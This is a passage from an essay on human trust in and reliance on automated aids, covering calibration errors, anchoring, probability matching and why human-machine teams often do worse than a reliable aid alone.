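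It makes sense that monitoring follows trust more closely than use does. The inspector who has no other way to sort her last forty parts must use the detector whatever she thinks of it, but she can still decide how often to check its results. This fits Nguyen's view that trusting something involves no longer questioning it. A designer who sees only that operators keep the machine on may therefore miss that they are watching it anxiously and neglecting their other work.

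Checking takes time, so a heavy workload can also keep people from checking a machine they distrust. In one of the studies Patton reviewed, people with a heavier workload looked at the automated task less even though they trusted the automation less, apparently because they were too busy.

### How well people judge reliability

Patton cites experiments, including some by Hutchinson and colleagues, in which people used more reliable automated aids more often but still underestimated them. For example, people might use an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time more than one that is right 60 per cent of the time, but less than its accuracy warrants.

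In other experiments, people agreed with an aid at a rate close to its reliability, a pattern known as *probability matching*. This is a poor strategy for someone with no other information, though it may look like good calibration. It is good for trust to match a machine's reliability, but usually not for the rate of use to match it. If a detector is right about 80 per cent of parts, an inspector who always follows it is also right about 80 per cent. If she follows it on a random 80 per cent of parts and does the opposite on the rest, she is right only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 of the time, or 68 per cent.

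Telling people how reliable a machine is helps only if the figure is right. In a 2016 experiment described by Patton, Barg-Walkow and Rogers told people that an aid was either more or less reliable than it was. As people used the aid, their estimates moved towards the truth but did not reach it. The false figure had acted as an *anchor*, a starting point from which people adjust too little. In Bayesian terms, they either gave the stated figure too much weight relative to their own observations or had too few observations to outweigh it.

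Beliefs about reliability can affect behaviour even when the machine stays the same. Patton reports that Bowden and colleagues changed people's impression of an aid's reliability, and that both trust and dependent behaviour rose or fell with that impression. In a driving study that Jieun Lee cites, an introduction meant to promote trust in an automated driving system led drivers to pay less attention. False claims about reliability could therefore lead people to rely on an unreliable machine and make them less likely to notice its faults.

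High expectations can also cause disuse. Jieun Lee cites work by Dzindolet and colleagues suggesting that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it once they find that it isn't. Early errors are particularly harmful to both trust and use. An inspector who sees the detector fail on its second casting has little else to judge it by, so she can reasonably lower her estimate of its reliability sharply. But if she then stops using it, she may never see the next hundred correct results. Telling her in advance that the detector will miss about one crack in twenty could prevent this, because she would expect an occasional miss.

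In two experiments, with 208 and 163 participants, Short tested how people use a forecast whose reliability is known to the experimenter. Participants had to decide whether to close a school because of snow, and the rule was to close it if at least six inches fell. An automated forecast indicated the correct decision 70 or 90 per cent of the time. If the forecast was three inches and five fell, the error did no harm, because the school should have stayed open either way. If the forecast was four inches and six fell, the error was equally large but indicated the wrong decision.

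Higher reliability increased trust, dependent behaviour and accuracy, but people followed the 90 per cent forecast less than they should have. Some also saw the raw data behind the forecast, which tended to help more when the forecast was less reliable. This is to be expected, since a poor forecast has more errors to catch, and people who second-guess a very good one will often be wrong.

A single reliability figure also doesn't show whether a machine tends to miss things or to raise false alarms. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (2026) examines this using an imperfect decision aid in a simulated drone task about avoiding collisions. Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms reduced both compliance and narrow reliance, which suggests that two aids with the same overall accuracy can affect their users quite differently.

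### Why teams do worse than their machines

Work by Bartlett and McCarley and others, which both Patton and Short cite, shows how this misjudgement hurts performance. People with an aid usually do better than people without one, but often no better than the aid would alone, and sometimes worse. The shortfall is largest when the aid is very reliable, which Bartlett and McCarley call "ironic efficiency".

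Short infers from this that people depend on automation less when it is more reliable. That does not follow, and in Short's own experiments higher reliability *increased* dependent behaviour. Suppose an inspector who is right about 80 per cent of parts overrules her detector on a random 20 per cent of them and uses her own judgement instead:

| Detector alone | Inspector and detector together |
|---|---|
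| 70% | 72% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 92% |

She overrules all three detectors equally often. This improves the result with the worst detector, because she is better than it is, but makes the result worse with the best one. To avoid that loss, she would have to overrule a better detector less often, or overrule it mainly on the parts it gets wrong. People in experiments rely more on better aids, but apparently not enough to avoid the loss.

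In Patton's ship task, people were right 43 per cent of the time with an aid that highlighted the hostile ship on 74 per cent of trials. The difference can't be read as an even larger loss, because the two figures measure different things. The aid sometimes highlighted several ships at once, and people also had to say whether the hostile ship was hunting or shadowing them. A fair comparison between a team and its machine requires the same task and standard for both.

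### What a low correlation means for trust as dependence

The low correlations between people's trust in a machine, as measured by questionnaires, and their use of it may count against the idea that trust is a form of dependence, depending on which part of the idea one has in mind. If trust is an act, as Dumouchel holds, behaviour is itself a sign of trust, and a low correlation shows only that the questionnaires measure something else. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's terms, the questionnaires mostly measure evaluation, and a good evaluation leads to reliance only if the person also believes she depends on the machine.

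Even people who decided perfectly could produce a low correlation. Suppose everyone relies on a machine exactly when its estimated reliability is above their own break-even point. Their estimates are spread evenly between 0.7 and 0.9, and have no connection with their break-even points. The correlation between estimate and reliance then depends on how much the break-even points vary:

| Break-even points | Correlation between estimated reliability and relying |
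|---|---|
| 0.8 for everyone | 0.87 |
| Spread evenly from 0.6 to 1 | 0.29 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.14 |

The last figure is close to Patton's average, although in this example nobody acts against their own estimate. When people's needs and alternatives vary much more than their opinions of the machine, their needs largely determine who uses it.

This does not prove that the low correlations have this cause. The people in one experiment usually have the same task and the same rewards, so their break-even points probably don't span the full range from 0 to 1, though people still differ in skill and in how much they dislike effort and mind being wrong. Questionnaires are also imprecise, which would lower the correlation too. And people may be inconsistent, as the six operators in Jieun Lee's dairy who never changed modes might suggest.

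Patton's third experiment gives the account some direct support, because use rose with the difficulty of the task while trust stayed almost level. In the second experiment, however, people's actual need for the aid, measured by how badly they did alone, was unrelated to how often they chose it. This is evidence against the view that people rely on machines when they objectively depend on them. It is weaker evidence against Falcone and Castelfranchi, who hold that behaviour is guided by the dependence people *believe* in. In the third experiment, self-confidence correlated with actual performance at only 0.34, so many people must have been wrong about how much help they needed.

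A stricter test would give all participants the same stakes and the same alternative, such as a second aid whose reliability they all know, and ask for their estimates before they choose. Their break-even points would then be nearly equal, and the correlation between trust and use should be much higher than 0.15. If the correlation stayed that low, differences in need could not explain it.
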